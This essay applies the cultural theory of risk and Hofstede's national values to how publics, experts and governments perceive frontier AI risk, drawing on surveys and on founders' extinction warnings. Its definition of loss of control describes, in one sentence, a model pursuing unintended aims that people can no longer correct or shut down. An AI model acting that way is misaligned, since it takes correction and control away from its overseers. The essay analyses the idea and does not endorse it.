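# The cultural theory of risk and national differences over frontier AI: what it explains and what it predicts for international safety agreements

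## What the cultural theory of risk claims, and what frontier AI risk is

The cultural theory of risk tries to explain why people fear some dangers and overlook others. Its founders, the British anthropologist Mary Douglas and the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, held that people fear the dangers that threaten their preferred way of organising society. Governments and publics rank the dangers of the same AI models differently, and some observers attribute the differences to culture. If they are right, culture may also limit which AI safety agreements states will sign and keep. But Douglas and Wildavsky wanted to explain disputes within a society, above all the American dispute over nuclear power and pollution, so applying their theory to differences between nations takes an extra step.

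### Danger and blame

Douglas studied anthropology at Oxford in the 1940s, when anthropologists accepted that communities use misfortune for political ends. Her standard example, in *Risk and Blame* (Douglas, 1992), is how mourners explain a woman's death. In one community they say that she broke a taboo or offended the ancestors, and the survivors purify themselves and resolve to obey the rules. In another they say that a rival with stronger magic killed her, and they seek compensation or revenge. In a third they blame an enemy of the whole community, often a hidden traitor, whom everyone must hunt down. Each community has a small stock of such explanations and tends to favour the one that suits the way its members live together, because blaming a danger on somebody's bad conduct gives everybody else a reason to police that conduct.

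All of this can hold when the danger is real. *Cultural theory and risk* (Tansey and O'Riordan, 1999), a review of the field, retells the case of the Hima, cattle herders in Uganda who believe that cattle sicken and die if women come into contact with them. Cattle do sicken and die, and the belief adds a cause that keeps men's and women's roles apart. Foul water was likewise a constant danger in fourteenth-century Europe, but it became a political issue only when the persecution of Jews began and their neighbours accused them of poisoning the wells.

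For years Douglas assumed that modern societies had escaped this pattern, because science could trace a harm to its real cause and blame would follow the evidence. Then, in the 1960s and 1970s, people began attacking technology itself as a source of danger, and the accusations looked familiar to her. Wildavsky pressed her, asking whether her anthropology was "just museum stuff", and together they worked out a single theory for tribal and industrial societies. She came to accept one exception to the rule that communities live by blaming. The anthropologist Michael Thompson persuaded her that Buddhist Sherpa communities in Nepal hold together without blaming anyone, though only by a heroic effort at reconciliation.

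### Grid, group and the four worldviews

To relate blame to a community's form, the theory needs a way to classify communities, and Douglas used two dimensions. *Group* is how strongly a person's life is bound up with membership of a bounded collective. In a late lecture, *A History of Grid and Group Cultural Theory*, she put people who attend church only on Sundays near the low end and the convent, which demands a whole life, at the high end. *Grid* is how far rank, roles and rules determine a person's conduct. She illustrated it with an example from the sociologist Basil Bernstein. In a high-grid family, the youngest goes to bed first and the eldest last, without discussion, and each person has a set place at the table. In a low-grid family, the children demand reasons and negotiate bedtime one by one.

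Combining the two dimensions gives four kinds of social life, each with a worldview that justifies it. High grid and high group produce a hierarchy, such as an army or a civil service, where everyone has a place and the whole looks after its parts. Low grid and low group produce a setting like the market, where people make and drop ties as it suits them and are regulated by competition more than by rules. Low grid and high group produce a commune or a protest group, which has a strong sense of "us" and no internal ranks. High grid and low group describe people who live under other people's rules without a group to support them. Douglas placed prisoners and the very poor there, along with the Queen of England, whose life was constrained by protocol. People who hold the four worldviews are called, in that order, hierarchists, individualists, egalitarians and fatalists, though the labels vary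 by author. Thompson added a fifth type, the hermit, who withdraws from social ties altogether.

Each worldview comes with a picture of nature. The ecologist C. S. Holling noticed that people who studied forests, fisheries and grasslands worked from one of four assumptions about how much disturbance an ecosystem could take. He pictured each assumption as a ball resting on a landscape, and cultural theorists then matched these to the four worldviews.

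| Worldview | Grid, group | Nature is | The ball | Attitude to a risky technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualist | low, low | robust | lies at the bottom of a deep cup and rolls back after any push | let people try it and learn from mistakes |
| Hierarchist | high, high | robust within limits | sits in a shallow dip, and a hard push sends it over the rim | let experts find the limits and officials enforce them |
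| Egalitarian | low, high | fragile | balances on an upturned cup | treat it as dangerous until someone proves it safe |
| Fatalist | high, low | capricious | rests on a flat surface and may roll anywhere | take what comes |

Each kind of social life goes with the view of nature needed to justify it. If nature is robust, no single person's experiment can ruin everybody, so nobody needs an authority to restrain trade. If nature is robust only up to a limit, somebody has to know where that limit is, which gives experts and regulators a claim to obedience. If nature is fragile, every large company or ministry is a threat, as groups that distrust rank already suspect. And people who have no say in decisions lose little by believing that planning is useless.

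People with different worldviews also think differently about time. Thompson (1980), in *An Outline of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, argued that the entrepreneur expects the long term to resemble the short term and so finds "business as usual" forecasts credible. The member of an egalitarian sect expects a good long term only if people change their ways radically now. The bureaucrat, whose office will outlast its holder, weighs the short and long term separately and trusts the middle-of-the-road forecast. Thompson deduced these attitudes from a diagram and presented them as a hypothesis.

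Cultural theorists disagree about how consistently a person holds one worldview across settings. Douglas expected people to seek consistency, so someone from a hierarchical family would pick a hierarchical job. Steve Rayner, another anthropologist of the school, thought people "flit like butterflies" between settings and argue in whatever terms suit each one, as Tansey and O'Riordan report. If Rayner is right, survey tests of the theory that sort people into four worldviews measure something less stable than it appears.

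### *Risk and Culture* and its critics

Douglas and Wildavsky applied the scheme to industrial society in *Risk and Culture* (1982), starting from the number of dangers people face. Wildavsky's article *Pollution as Moral Coercion* (1982) summarises the reasoning. Nobody can list everything that might do harm, let alone guard against all of it. Asbestos looked safe for decades, and a mild substance may become poisonous in combination with another. Science can explain and predict, but it cannot rank dangers, because that also requires judging what is worth protecting. So people attend to a few dangers and neglect the rest.

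The book's first example is a people in Zaire who suffered from fever, leprosy, ulcers and parasites, but singled out barrenness, bronchitis and lightning for worry and action. Douglas and Wildavsky saw no reason to think Americans chose their fears any differently. Wildavsky observed that fears came in bundles. Those most worried about foreign attack tended to worry less about pollution, and those who wanted strong measures against street crime were not as alarmed by unequal incomes. These bundles make sense as defences of a way of life. People who like the existing order fear invaders and criminals, while people who think it unjust fear what its industries do. Wildavsky argued for a cultural explanation by ruling out two others. If danger were simply a property of the object, people would not disagree about it so strongly, and a technology accepted in one decade would not cause outrage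 in the next. If some people were merely timid, they would be timid about everything.

People have to select among dangers, but it does not follow that social organisation determines which ones they select. A recent accident or the severity of the harm could also determine this, and the theory has competed with such explanations ever since.

The book's main case was American environmentalism. By the 1970s Americans lived longer than earlier generations but felt more at risk, and Douglas and Wildavsky looked for a social cause. They divided the country into a "center" of large hierarchies and markets and a "border" of voluntary groups that distrusted both. The Vietnam War and the Watergate scandal had weakened faith in the center. According to a June 1982 review in Kirkus Reviews, the book also attributed the rise of the new groups partly to the growing number of affluent graduates and service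 jobs.

A voluntary group can always lose its members, and it cannot pay or punish them to make them stay. Because it starts without authority, it tends to adopt equality as its principle, which makes leadership and decisions even harder. An outside threat helps hold the group together, especially if the threat is large and hard to reverse. The groups that the book called sects therefore focused on global damage and on unlikely catastrophes such as a reactor meltdown, and they blamed the harm on the greed of the center. The book contrasted them with the Sierra Club, an old and rather hierarchical conservation society. When rapid growth under an energetic leader threatened to change the club's character, its members voted him down. He left to found Friends of the Earth, which was officially egalitarian and campaigned against pollution.

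The book's publisher, the University of California Press, still prints a line from *Nature* calling it creative and refreshing, but other readers thought that it explained away real hazards. A review in The New York Review of Books in September 1982 complained that Douglas and Wildavsky did not emphasize the obvious distinction between imagined and real dangers. The Hima believe that a person who eats vegetables and then drinks milk will harm the cows, which is false, whereas most industrial pollutants do cause discomfort or disease. The reviewer thought nobody needs sociology to explain fear of a gas terminal on an island in the Thames, where a 1978 British government report had put the chance of a single accident killing more than 1,500 people at one in a thousand each year. The reviewer also criticized the book's closing plea for resilient central institutions, because its analysis would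 equally well support a call for more border groups, to force new dangers on everyone's attention in time.

Douglas answered in *Risk and Blame* that critics had misread the argument. She was studying how dangers become political, and she did not doubt that they existed. "The dangers are only too horribly real," she wrote, and her comparison between cultures depended on this, because people always link a real danger to conduct they already disapprove of. Verweij, Ney and Thompson (2022) were still defending the theory in *Cultural Theory's contributions to climate science*, against a philosopher's charge that it encourages the denial of climate science. They quoted Douglas's reply and added that worldviews change with experience, since people whose expectations repeatedly fail start to look for another outlook. They also acknowledged that other cultural theorists have often criticised *Risk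 and Culture* as an inaccurate application of the theory, and that Douglas accepted some of the criticism within a few years.

Her reply refutes the claim that the theory treats hazards as fictions. It leaves open how much of a given fear comes from the hazard and how much from the worldview, and a book that relied largely on anecdote could not measure how much each contributed. In a later book, quoted by Verweij and colleagues, Wildavsky wrote that theories like his explain how people perceive risk but are "out of place in determining risk consequences". Cultural theory therefore cannot settle whether advanced AI is dangerous, and at most it can predict who will think so and whom they will blame.

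### Frontier AI risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Frontier AI risk is the risk of severe harm from such models, mainly through misuse, loss of human control or large-scale accidents. Misuse would include a terrorist using a model to help make a pathogen, or a criminal group using one to break into the computers that run a power grid. Loss of control means that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend and people can no longer correct it or shut it down. An accident could happen without malice or unintended aims, for example, if many banks or hospitals relied on one model and suffered from the same fault on the same day.

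Much of what worries people about AI falls outside this definition. A clerk may expect software to take her job, and a patient may not want a company to read his medical file, without either believing that an AI model could cause a catastrophe. Driverless cars also fall outside it, since they are built for a single task and their crashes happen one at a time and are counted in accident statistics. A survey of whether AI makes people nervous combines all these worries in one number, so a country can score high because people fear losing their jobs, even if few of them have thought about loss of control.

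Frontier AI risk is a promising subject for cultural theory, as a classification by the British geographer John Adams helps to show. In a handbook chapter also called *Risk and Culture*, Adams (2016) sorted risks by how people come to know them. People perceive some directly, as when they climb a tree, and know others, such as cholera, only through science. The third kind, "virtual risk", covers cases in which scientists do not know or cannot agree, so people rely on judgement, which their worldview colours. Adams put low-level radiation and, more contentiously, global warming in this class. Frontier AI risk seems clearly to belong there too, because there is no long record of catastrophes to count and specialists differ widely over the odds. If worldviews influence people's fear of any risks, frontier AI should be one of them.

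### What a country's perception can mean

Claims such as "China welcomes AI" or "Americans fear AI" may rest on surveys of the public, on the beliefs of the country's AI researchers and other experts, or on what the government declares in its strategies, laws and diplomatic statements. These can differ. Risk researchers established long ago that the public and experts see risks differently, and a government may play up a danger to gain influence abroad or play it down to protect an industry at home. The government's position matters most for international agreements, because governments sign them. But worldviews belong to people and the institutions they live in, so anyone who explains a treaty by worldviews has to show how those worldviews affect the negotiations.

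A harder problem is that cultural theorists themselves hold that all four worldviews exist in every country. Douglas wrote that the four are "normally present in any collectivity" and at war with one another. The preface to Thompson's paper rejects explanations by national culture outright, arguing that they ignore the polarised debates within each nation. Tansey and O'Riordan repeat an early caution that grid and group describe social environments and cannot distinguish whole societies. On this view, there is no single "Chinese" or "American" perception of risk for the theory to explain.

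The cultural theory of risk was made to explain disagreements within a country, which a single national view would hide. In Adams's account of the British argument over compulsory seat belts, hierarchists in Parliament, who trusted rules, proposed the law. Individualists objected that adults should be free to take risks that endanger nobody else. Egalitarians took little interest until someone pointed out that drivers wearing belts might drive less carefully and hit more pedestrians and cyclists.

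Yet the founders did compare nations. *Risk and Culture* has a chapter called "America is a Border Country" and asks why the United States, more than other modern societies, has fostered strong environmental groups. In *Risk and Blame*, Douglas suggested that France, Russia and England had been less politically alert to technological risk because America had "gone farther down the path of cultural individualism", where people use talk of risk to defend the individual against powerful institutions. These explanations are in tension. The first has egalitarian groups raising the alarm, while the second attributes America's alertness to individualism, the worldview that pictures nature as robust. Both could hold if egalitarians express their fears in a language of risk that comes from the country's individualism. But because the theory can explain the same national difference in either way, it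 has not yet predicted that difference.

In a stricter version, countries could differ in their mix of worldviews, either in how many people hold each one or in which one prevails in the ministries and companies that decide. This is consistent with Douglas, who allowed that one worldview may dominate a community while the others persist, and with Rayner, who treated the four as building blocks of larger bodies such as nation states. Saying that culture makes Beijing see frontier AI differently from Washington would then mean, for instance, that hierarchists are more numerous or more powerful in China, and that hierarchists in both countries see the technology in much the same way. Researchers can check both parts of that claim if they can measure worldviews in both countries. If the mix turns out to be similar, cultural theory predicts much the same disagreement over AI within each capital,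 and the difference between the capitals must come from something else, whether national values of the kind Geert Hofstede measured, interests and institutions, or the danger itself.

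## The case that worldviews decide which AI dangers people fear

Comparing the mix of worldviews in Beijing and Washington requires knowing what each worldview should lead people to fear about AI, which few cultural theorists have tried to specify. An early exception is the British social scientist Perri 6, in the two-part article *Ethics, Regulation and the New Artificial Intelligence* (2001). Working in the tradition of the French sociologist Émile Durkheim, on whom Douglas also built, Perri 6 explained the fears that people project onto AI. According to the abstract of Part II, the fear of an AI takeover was a misplaced myth, though AI did raise genuine questions of accountability. Cultural theory cannot supply the technical grounds needed to dismiss that fear. One has to infer each worldview's fears about frontier AI from what cultural theorists wrote about nuclear power, pollution and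 liquefied gas.

The inference from worldview to feared danger starts from Douglas's point that a community blames dangers on conduct it already dislikes. Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who later built a psychological version of the theory, notes in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk* that, conversely, a belief about danger hurts a way of life when it makes the group's own typical activities look harmful. To predict what a group will fear and whom it will blame, one can therefore ask what its way of life depends on and which AI danger would discredit its opponents but not its own members. The remedy it will favor can be inferred from how its members already manage risk. Thompson sketched these approaches to managing risk in 1980 and called them the most speculative part of the theory.

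### Four profiles of AI fear

Egalitarians' fears are the easiest to predict, because a large outside threat like frontier AI helps hold their groups together. A few rich companies build the models, nobody else agreed to the risk, and a model that escaped human control might be impossible to recall. The theory therefore predicts that egalitarians will fear irreversible harm most and blame the companies, their investors and the officials who let them proceed. Thompson observed that such groups accept no "background" level of risk and blame someone for every misfortune. The theory also predicts that they will want a halt until the makers prove their models safe and the people exposed to the danger consent. Licensing by experts would not satisfy them, because it would put experts above everyone else. According to Wildavsky (1993), in *Toward Cultural Institutional Pluralism*, egalitarians regard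 giving up some equality as abandoning their way of life, so a bargain with the companies would not satisfy them either.

Some critics of AI come close to this profile. In *AI Policy for Whom?*, Ericson, Carli and colleagues blame "hegemonic neoliberal ideology" for the state of AI policy and complain that even the European Union's AI Act puts growth and innovation ahead of justice and collective welfare. They match the profile in what they blame, but they object to injustice rather than catastrophe. In *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), Oldenburg and Papyshev, who do not use cultural theory, find a similar division of public argument about AI risk into three camps: existential-risk proponents, who stress catastrophe; accelerationists, who want to unleash the technology; and critical scholars, who concentrate on the present.

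The theory has difficulty explaining this division. *Risk and Culture* (1982) claims that egalitarian groups emphasise the largest and least reversible dangers, so critics of corporate power should talk about extinction the most. A cultural theorist could answer that egalitarians choose dangers they can blame on their opponents, and that a warning of extinction is little use against the companies once their own chief executives have signed it. That is plausible, but nobody would have predicted the division from the book.

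Egalitarian alarm may still be useful. Thompson, writing in 1980 about groups that warned of human extinction, thought that people who search so hard for dangers will probably find some real ones that everyone else has missed.

Hierarchists depend on everyone knowing who is in charge of what. Frontier AI could upset this by giving an amateur the skills of a trained virologist, or by making decisions that no official has approved. The theory therefore predicts that hierarchists will fear disorder and blame people who hold dangerous abilities without authority, such as criminals, foreign agents and companies that publish their models for anyone to download. It also predicts that they will favour licences for developers, accredited testers and a graded set of rules. Thompson noted that bureaucracies divide risks among departments and miss those that belong to no single department. They sometimes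 respond by creating a new high-status agency that works across the others, as the United States had just done for energy. The obvious counterpart for AI would be a national agency with power over several ministries.

Kahan's account suggests that hierarchists are calmer and dismiss most warnings about technology because these imply that society's leaders are incompetent. The two accounts are compatible if a hierarchist's judgement depends on who controls the model. The same model should then seem safe to hierarchists in a defence ministry but dangerous on a teenager's laptop. Survey researchers could test this by describing the same model to all respondents and varying only who controls it.

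Individualists need the freedom to try things and keep what they win. Kahan expects them to dismiss technological dangers, because believing in the dangers would lead to restrictions on commerce. If the theory is right, they will worry most about AI ending competition, either because one company or government monopolises the best models or because a regulator forbids newcomers to build their own. They will blame officials and established companies that lobby for rules their rivals cannot afford. They will prefer more competitors, insurance, and lawsuits after a harm over rules that require permission in advance. The accelerationists Oldenburg and Papyshev describe share much of this profile.

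Yet the theory does allow for individualists who worry about AI. Thompson thought that individualists dislike institutions that turn voluntary risks into involuntary ones, but he also noted that entrepreneurs often "export" their risks to other people. He wrote that coal mining kills only coal miners, while nuclear power may kill you and me. Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in this respect, so an individualist who expects to bear the exported risk has a principled reason to object.

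Fatalists see only the near future clearly and expect little from anybody. Wildavsky describes them as believing that somebody would take away any gain that cooperation did bring. They should fear what AI may do to them next, such as taking their job or helping a swindler imitate a relative's voice, and regard catastrophe as one more thing beyond their control. Wildavsky calls them "equal opportunity loathers", so they should blame companies, regulators and protesters alike, and favor no particular remedy because they expect none to work. Wildavsky observed that hierarchists mistake their apathy for approval, egalitarians mistake it for disapproval, and individualists conclude that taking part is not worth the trouble. An AI company and a protest group could therefore each claim that the same silent people support it.

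Wildavsky argued that fear is selective, so people with different worldviews should differ in what they fear and not only in how much. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) sorted Americans in a survey of 5,255 people into four classes by their answers to nine questions about AI risk. Classes that worried more about AI also rated the hazards of driving in their community as more severe, and the study presents this as evidence for cultural theory. But when worry about AI and worry about road safety rise together, it looks more like general timidity than the defence of a way of life.

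### From worldviews to countries

The theory applies to countries only through the mix of worldviews in each. Thompson, Ellis and Wildavsky applied it this way in *Cultural Theory* (1990), which presents the typology as valid for all times and places. They reanalysed the classic studies of national political culture, which had relied mostly on hierarchy and individualism, and argued that adding egalitarianism and fatalism makes countries easier to compare.

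The book's key idea is the "requisite variety condition", which holds that no worldview can survive alone. Egalitarians need inequalities to oppose, individualists need someone to enforce property rights, hierarchists need disorder to overcome, and fatalists need people more active than themselves to avoid. In a review of the book quoted by the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, the sociologist Barry Schwartz similarly argued that hierarchies would stagnate without the energy of individualists, and that egalitarians need some hierarchy to settle disputes. This mutual dependence would explain why all four worldviews turn up in every country. Thompson had already suggested estimating their proportions by placing a sample of people on the grid and group dimensions and seeing where they cluster.

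Policy depends on how much influence institutions give each worldview, as well as on how many people hold it. For example, Wildavsky thought that George Washington, John Adams and Jimmy Carter failed because they governed as though American society were a hierarchy, when most Americans were individualists or egalitarians. In the Soviet Union, the party hierarchy nearly eliminated the individualist and egalitarian forces, which Wildavsky thought helped bring about the country's collapse. The same reasoning can apply to AI. If a technical ministry licenses models in private, hierarchists will have the most influence, whatever the public thinks. If citizens can easily sue AI companies or force a referendum, egalitarians will have more influence.

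A European episode shows how an institution can amplify a fear. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) describes how Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, included a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament. A year later, in October 2024, the Commission made Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist prominent in AI safety, chair of one of the working groups drafting its code of practice for AI. The warning did not need the support of most Europeans once an institution that respects credentials had accepted it. The theory also predicts that a hierarchy will respond to an alarm by appointing an expert to a committee. But officials of any worldview might consult a famous scientist because he could be right, so the episode illustrates the theory but is weak evidence for it.

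Classifying whole places is also harder than the scheme makes it look. Wildavsky drew on the political scientist Robert Putnam's study of Italy, which found that regions where many people had formed choral societies became richer and better governed a century later. Wildavsky called these regions the most individualistic because their people organised cooperation freely. Another cultural theorist might classify a choir that rehearses every week as a strong group. Unless researchers classify a country before they look at its policy, they can always find a worldview that fits the policy.

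### Two invented countries

An invented example shows which differences between countries the theory predicts and which it does not. Suppose that people with the same worldview worry about AI at the same rate in two countries, and that only the share of people who hold each worldview differs.

| Worldview | Share who worry | Share of country A | Worried people in A, as % of population | Share of country B | Worried people in B, as % of population |
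|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualist | 30% | 40% | 12 | 20% | 6 |
| Hierarchist | 50% | 20% | 10 | 45% | 22.5 |
| Egalitarian | 80% | 25% | 20 | 20% | 16 |
| Fatalist | 60% | 15% | 9 | 15% | 9 |
| Everyone | | 100% | 51 | 100% | 53.5 |

Country A has twice as many individualists as country B and less than half as many hierarchists. Yet 51% of people worry in A and 53.5% in B, a gap too small to distinguish from chance in a poll of a thousand people in each country. The totals are close because B has fewer of the calmest people but also fewer of the most frightened. A pollster who asked only whether people worried about AI would conclude that culture made no difference.

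A and B differ in who is worried. Egalitarians are the largest group among the worried in A, at 39%, while hierarchists are the largest in B, at 42%. If the profiles are right, worried people will most often demand a halt in A and licences in B. Policy could diverge even further, because 28% of A's population are individualists who do not worry at all, and the government may do nothing if they have influence in the legislature.

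The example also shows limits on what the theory can explain. With these rates, a country's average must fall between 30% and 80% whatever its mix of worldviews, and turning a tenth of the population from individualists into egalitarians would raise it by only five points. If countries with broadly similar mixes differed by 30 or 40 points, people with the same worldview would have to be worrying at different rates in different countries, and something other than the mix would have to explain why.

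Hierarchists are the group whose level of worry is most likely to differ between countries. If they trust official judgement, they should be calm where the government promotes AI and anxious where it issues warnings. This fits cultural theory, because deference to authority is part of the hierarchist worldview. But researchers would then need to know the government's position before they could predict the public's fear, and they could not use that fear to explain the government's position.

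So the theory needs tests of who worries, what they worry about, and which remedy they want. The remedy is the most promising test, because a general measure of worry cannot easily substitute for it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to choose between regulatory packages that differed in their objective, mode and level. People who regarded AI mainly as a risk favoured safety over innovation by a much larger margin than people who saw little risk in it, but the two groups differed less over the mode and level of regulation. Left-right ideology was not a strong predictor of any of the three. Worry therefore predicts how much people value safety, but reveals little about what form of regulation they want. Cultural theorists say they can explain which form people prefer. The study did not measure grid or group, so it neither supports nor refutes that claim, though the weak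 effect of ideology is mildly discouraging, given how closely *Risk and Culture* tied fear of technology to political dissent.

### Founders who warn of catastrophe

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. All three co-founded companies that compete fiercely for customers, staff and investment, so cultural theory would class them as individualists. According to the theory, they should be among the least likely people to warn that their product might kill everyone, because the warning invites governments to restrict it. Thompson also expected entrepreneurs to see the long term as a continuation of the short term, but these founders forecast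 a radical break.

A cultural theorist could fairly reply that the theory describes tendencies, and that even in the invented countries 30% of individualists worry. But this doesn't explain why some worried individualists lead the industry that restrictions would hurt most.

The founders may not be individualists. People who run competitive companies can also belong to a close-knit community with strong shared beliefs, and the AI field has such a community. Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, describes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that AI could destroy humanity, as a key source of the AI industry's ideas who has influenced powerful people for two decades through blog posts and fan fiction. Some of his followers took jobs at the leading AI companies, hoping to make them safer. If founders take their fears from this community and their business habits from the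 market, they are doing what Rayner expected of people who move between settings.

Researchers could check this, because cultural theorists have proposed measures of group that don't depend on what people fear. Tansey and O'Riordan cite two, the share of a person's time spent in the group and how often the group meets. The reply would save the theory if founders who scored high on such measures warned of catastrophe and those who scored low did not. But if researchers identify a founder's close-knit community only after he has warned of catastrophe, the reply merely makes the theory harder to refute, because they could find one behind almost any frightened entrepreneur. Even a genuine community would not fit the egalitarian profile neatly. According to *The Stories We Govern By*, existential-risk proponents want global containment but also technical research on alignment, which means making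 AI systems pursue the aims people intend. That research leaves much of the problem to specialists, which is more of a hierarchist's remedy.

Founders may also have begun as ordinary individualists and changed their minds. Thompson (1984), in *The Cultural Construction of Nature and the Natural Destruction of Culture*, combined worldviews with the idea of "relative surprise", and cultural theorists accept that people may abandon a worldview when events keep contradicting it. Perhaps the founders saw their models improve alarmingly fast and stopped believing that the world forgives mistakes. The timing doesn't fit for at least one of them, because Altman wrote in February 2015, months before co-founding OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. If surprise did change a founder's mind, then evidence about AI overcame the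 worldview, as people who think the danger itself shapes opinion would expect.

A cultural theorist's most promising reply is to look at what the founders do about their fear. They warn of catastrophe but keep building AI. Anthropic has justified this by arguing that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-minded companies at the frontier than to leave it to others. In a diagram from 1980, Thompson summed up the entrepreneur's outlook in almost the same terms: if I don't do it, somebody else will. On this reading, the founders are still individualists who share the egalitarian's fear but respond to it by competing.

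This version can be tested, because it predicts that founders will blame reckless rivals more than the race itself and will prefer remedies that leave their own companies free to build. It is also a much narrower claim, since worldview now decides only whom people blame and what they want done, not which dangers they fear. There is evidence against even this narrower claim. In May 2023 Altman asked the United States Senate for a federal agency to license the most capable models, which is what a hierarchist would want. Critics suspected that OpenAI hoped to burden its smaller competitors with rules that it could afford to follow. If they were right, the request makes sense for an individualist, but commercial interest explains it just as well.

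## The case for national values

Most people who say that culture explains how countries see AI are thinking of national values, not grid and group. They mean that Germans are cautious, Americans prize their independence or Chinese people put the community first, and that each nation judges AI accordingly. This view has its own research tradition, which began with the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede. National values could explain why people with the same worldview might worry about AI at very different rates in two countries, which the mix of worldviews in each country cannot explain.

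In cultural theory, worldviews come from the way people live together. An official in Beijing may therefore judge risks much as an official in Washington does, and disagree with the protester outside his own ministry. The national-values view holds that the official and the protester absorbed the same basic values as children, and that both differ from their American counterparts. It gives each country a single score for each value, and Hofstede expected countries to keep their relative positions for generations. These scores don't measure conflict within a country, because Germany's average can be the same whether Germans agree with one another or split into hostile camps.

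Hofstede also used the word "individualism", but he meant a feature of countries where people mainly look after themselves and their immediate families. In cultural theory, individualism is a worldview that a person can hold in any country.

### What Hofstede measured

In *Culture's Consequences* (1980), Hofstede compared 40 countries, drawing on about 116,000 questionnaires from attitude surveys that IBM gave its staff around 1968 and 1972. The employees worked for the same company and often did the same jobs, so he reasoned that differences between countries' average answers came largely from nationality. He and later collaborators arrived at six dimensions: individualism, power distance (how readily people accept unequal power), masculinity (competition over care), long-term orientation, indulgence and uncertainty avoidance.

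Uncertainty avoidance, the dimension that researchers most often relate to new technology, is how uneasy a country's people are with ambiguous situations. Hofstede distinguished it from fear of risk. People in an uncertainty-avoiding country may happily drive fast, which is a familiar danger, and still hate a contract with vague terms. He calculated the score from three questions, about how often employees felt tense at work, whether they thought anyone should ever break a company rule, and how long they intended to stay:

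Uncertainty avoidance = 300 − 30 × *R* − *S* − 40 × *T*

*R* is the average response to the statement that nobody should break rules, from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). *T* is the average answer on tension, from 1 (always tense) to 5 (never tense), and *S* is the percentage who planned to leave within five years. A country with averages of 3 on both questions and 25% planning to leave would score 300 − 90 − 25 − 120 = 65, the same as Germany's published score. Hofstede chose the constants so that most countries would fall between 0 and 100.

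The three questions concern tension at work, attachment to rules and loyalty to an employer, so the score is relevant to AI only if all three reflect one underlying unease that extends to new machines. The British management scholar Brendan McSweeney objected in 2002 that one company's staff could not represent a nation, and that some countries had supplied fewer than two hundred respondents. Mainland China was not among the original countries. Hofstede estimated its scores later, so commentators on AI who cite them are relying on some of his weakest numbers.

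### Countries and persons

Even a sound country score may be a poor guide to the people who live there. The ecological fallacy is the assumption that what holds for groups also holds for their members. The sociologist W. S. Robinson gave the classic example in 1950, using the 1930 US census. Immigrants were somewhat more likely than natives to be illiterate (a correlation of +0.12 among individuals), but states with more immigrants had less illiteracy (a correlation of −0.53), because immigrants had settled in states where the natives read well.

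Similarly, the three components of uncertainty avoidance correlate across country averages, but Hofstede found that they hardly correlated among individual employees. A tense employee was not much more likely than a relaxed colleague to insist on the rules. Hofstede therefore warned against using the score to describe individuals.

The usual explanation of fear of AI, though, is that individuals feel threatened by the unknown, including AI. A correlation between countries cannot confirm a claim about individuals. A defender of national values could reply that values work through courts, schools and newspapers, which affect everyone in a country whatever their temperament. This is reasonable, but it makes the effect of values hard to separate from the effect of the institutions.

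### Uncertainty avoidance and fear of AI

*Government regulation or industry self-regulation of AI?* (Wilczek, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Eder, 2024) combines Hofstede's scores with the answers of 7,855 people in ten countries to a Eurobarometer survey from November 2019, three years before ChatGPT. The countries' scores ranged from 23 in Denmark to 93 in Poland. When asked what they feared AI could lead to, 50% of respondents chose situations where it is unclear who is responsible, such as an accident with a self-driving car, 44% chose discrimination, and 39% chose situations where there is nobody to complain to.

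People in more uncertainty-avoiding countries were more likely to have the first two concerns, after controls for age, gender, education, politics, internet use and the national media system. Each extra point on Hofstede's scale raised the odds of the first concern by 1.5% and of the second by 1.0%. Uncertainty avoidance was unrelated to concern about discrimination. This fits Hofstede's definition well, because only the first two concerns are about ambiguity.

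But the control for media systems weakens this finding. It sorted the ten countries into five pairs, and a regression with a separate term for each pair can estimate the effect of uncertainty avoidance only from differences within pairs. Ireland and the United Kingdom have the same score. Austria and Germany differ by five points, Denmark and Sweden by six, Italy and France by eleven, and the Czech Republic and Poland by nineteen. The result therefore depends mostly on how Poles differ from Czechs and the French from Italians, and those differences could have many causes. Without any controls, the correlation between uncertainty avoidance and the concern about complaints was 0.024, which means uncertainty avoidance accounted for less than a tenth of one percent of the variation in that concern.

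The same survey asked who should make sure that AI is developed ethically. Uncertainty-avoiding countries did not favour government action, as they should if unease about ambiguity makes people want rules. The raw correlation between uncertainty avoidance and wanting public intervention was −0.14, and it disappeared once the controls were added. Uncertainty avoidance was, however, associated with trusting the industry to deal with the problem itself. Wilczek and colleagues argue that uncertainty avoidance has an indirect effect, raising the two concerns, which in turn raise support for government regulation. But the concern that best predicted this support was discrimination, which roughly doubled the odds and was unrelated to uncertainty avoidance.

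A study of far more varied countries gives better evidence that nationality matters, though not that Hofstede's values do. *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, by Dong, Conway and colleagues, surveyed 500 people in each country, in samples representative by age and gender. Respondents rated from 0 to 100 how afraid they were of AI working as a doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker or journalist. Average fear was above 64 in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and below 53 in Turkey, Japan and China.

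To see whether chance could produce such differences, the researchers created 20 artificial countries by drawing respondents at random from the whole sample. Depending on the occupation, the variance between country averages was 1.0 to 4.2 for the artificial countries and 13.2 to 37.1 for the real ones. So countries do differ, typically by four to six points from the overall average. But individuals differ much more. Nationality accounted for only a few percent of the differences among the 10,000 respondents, judging by how far the averages of random groups of 500 varied.

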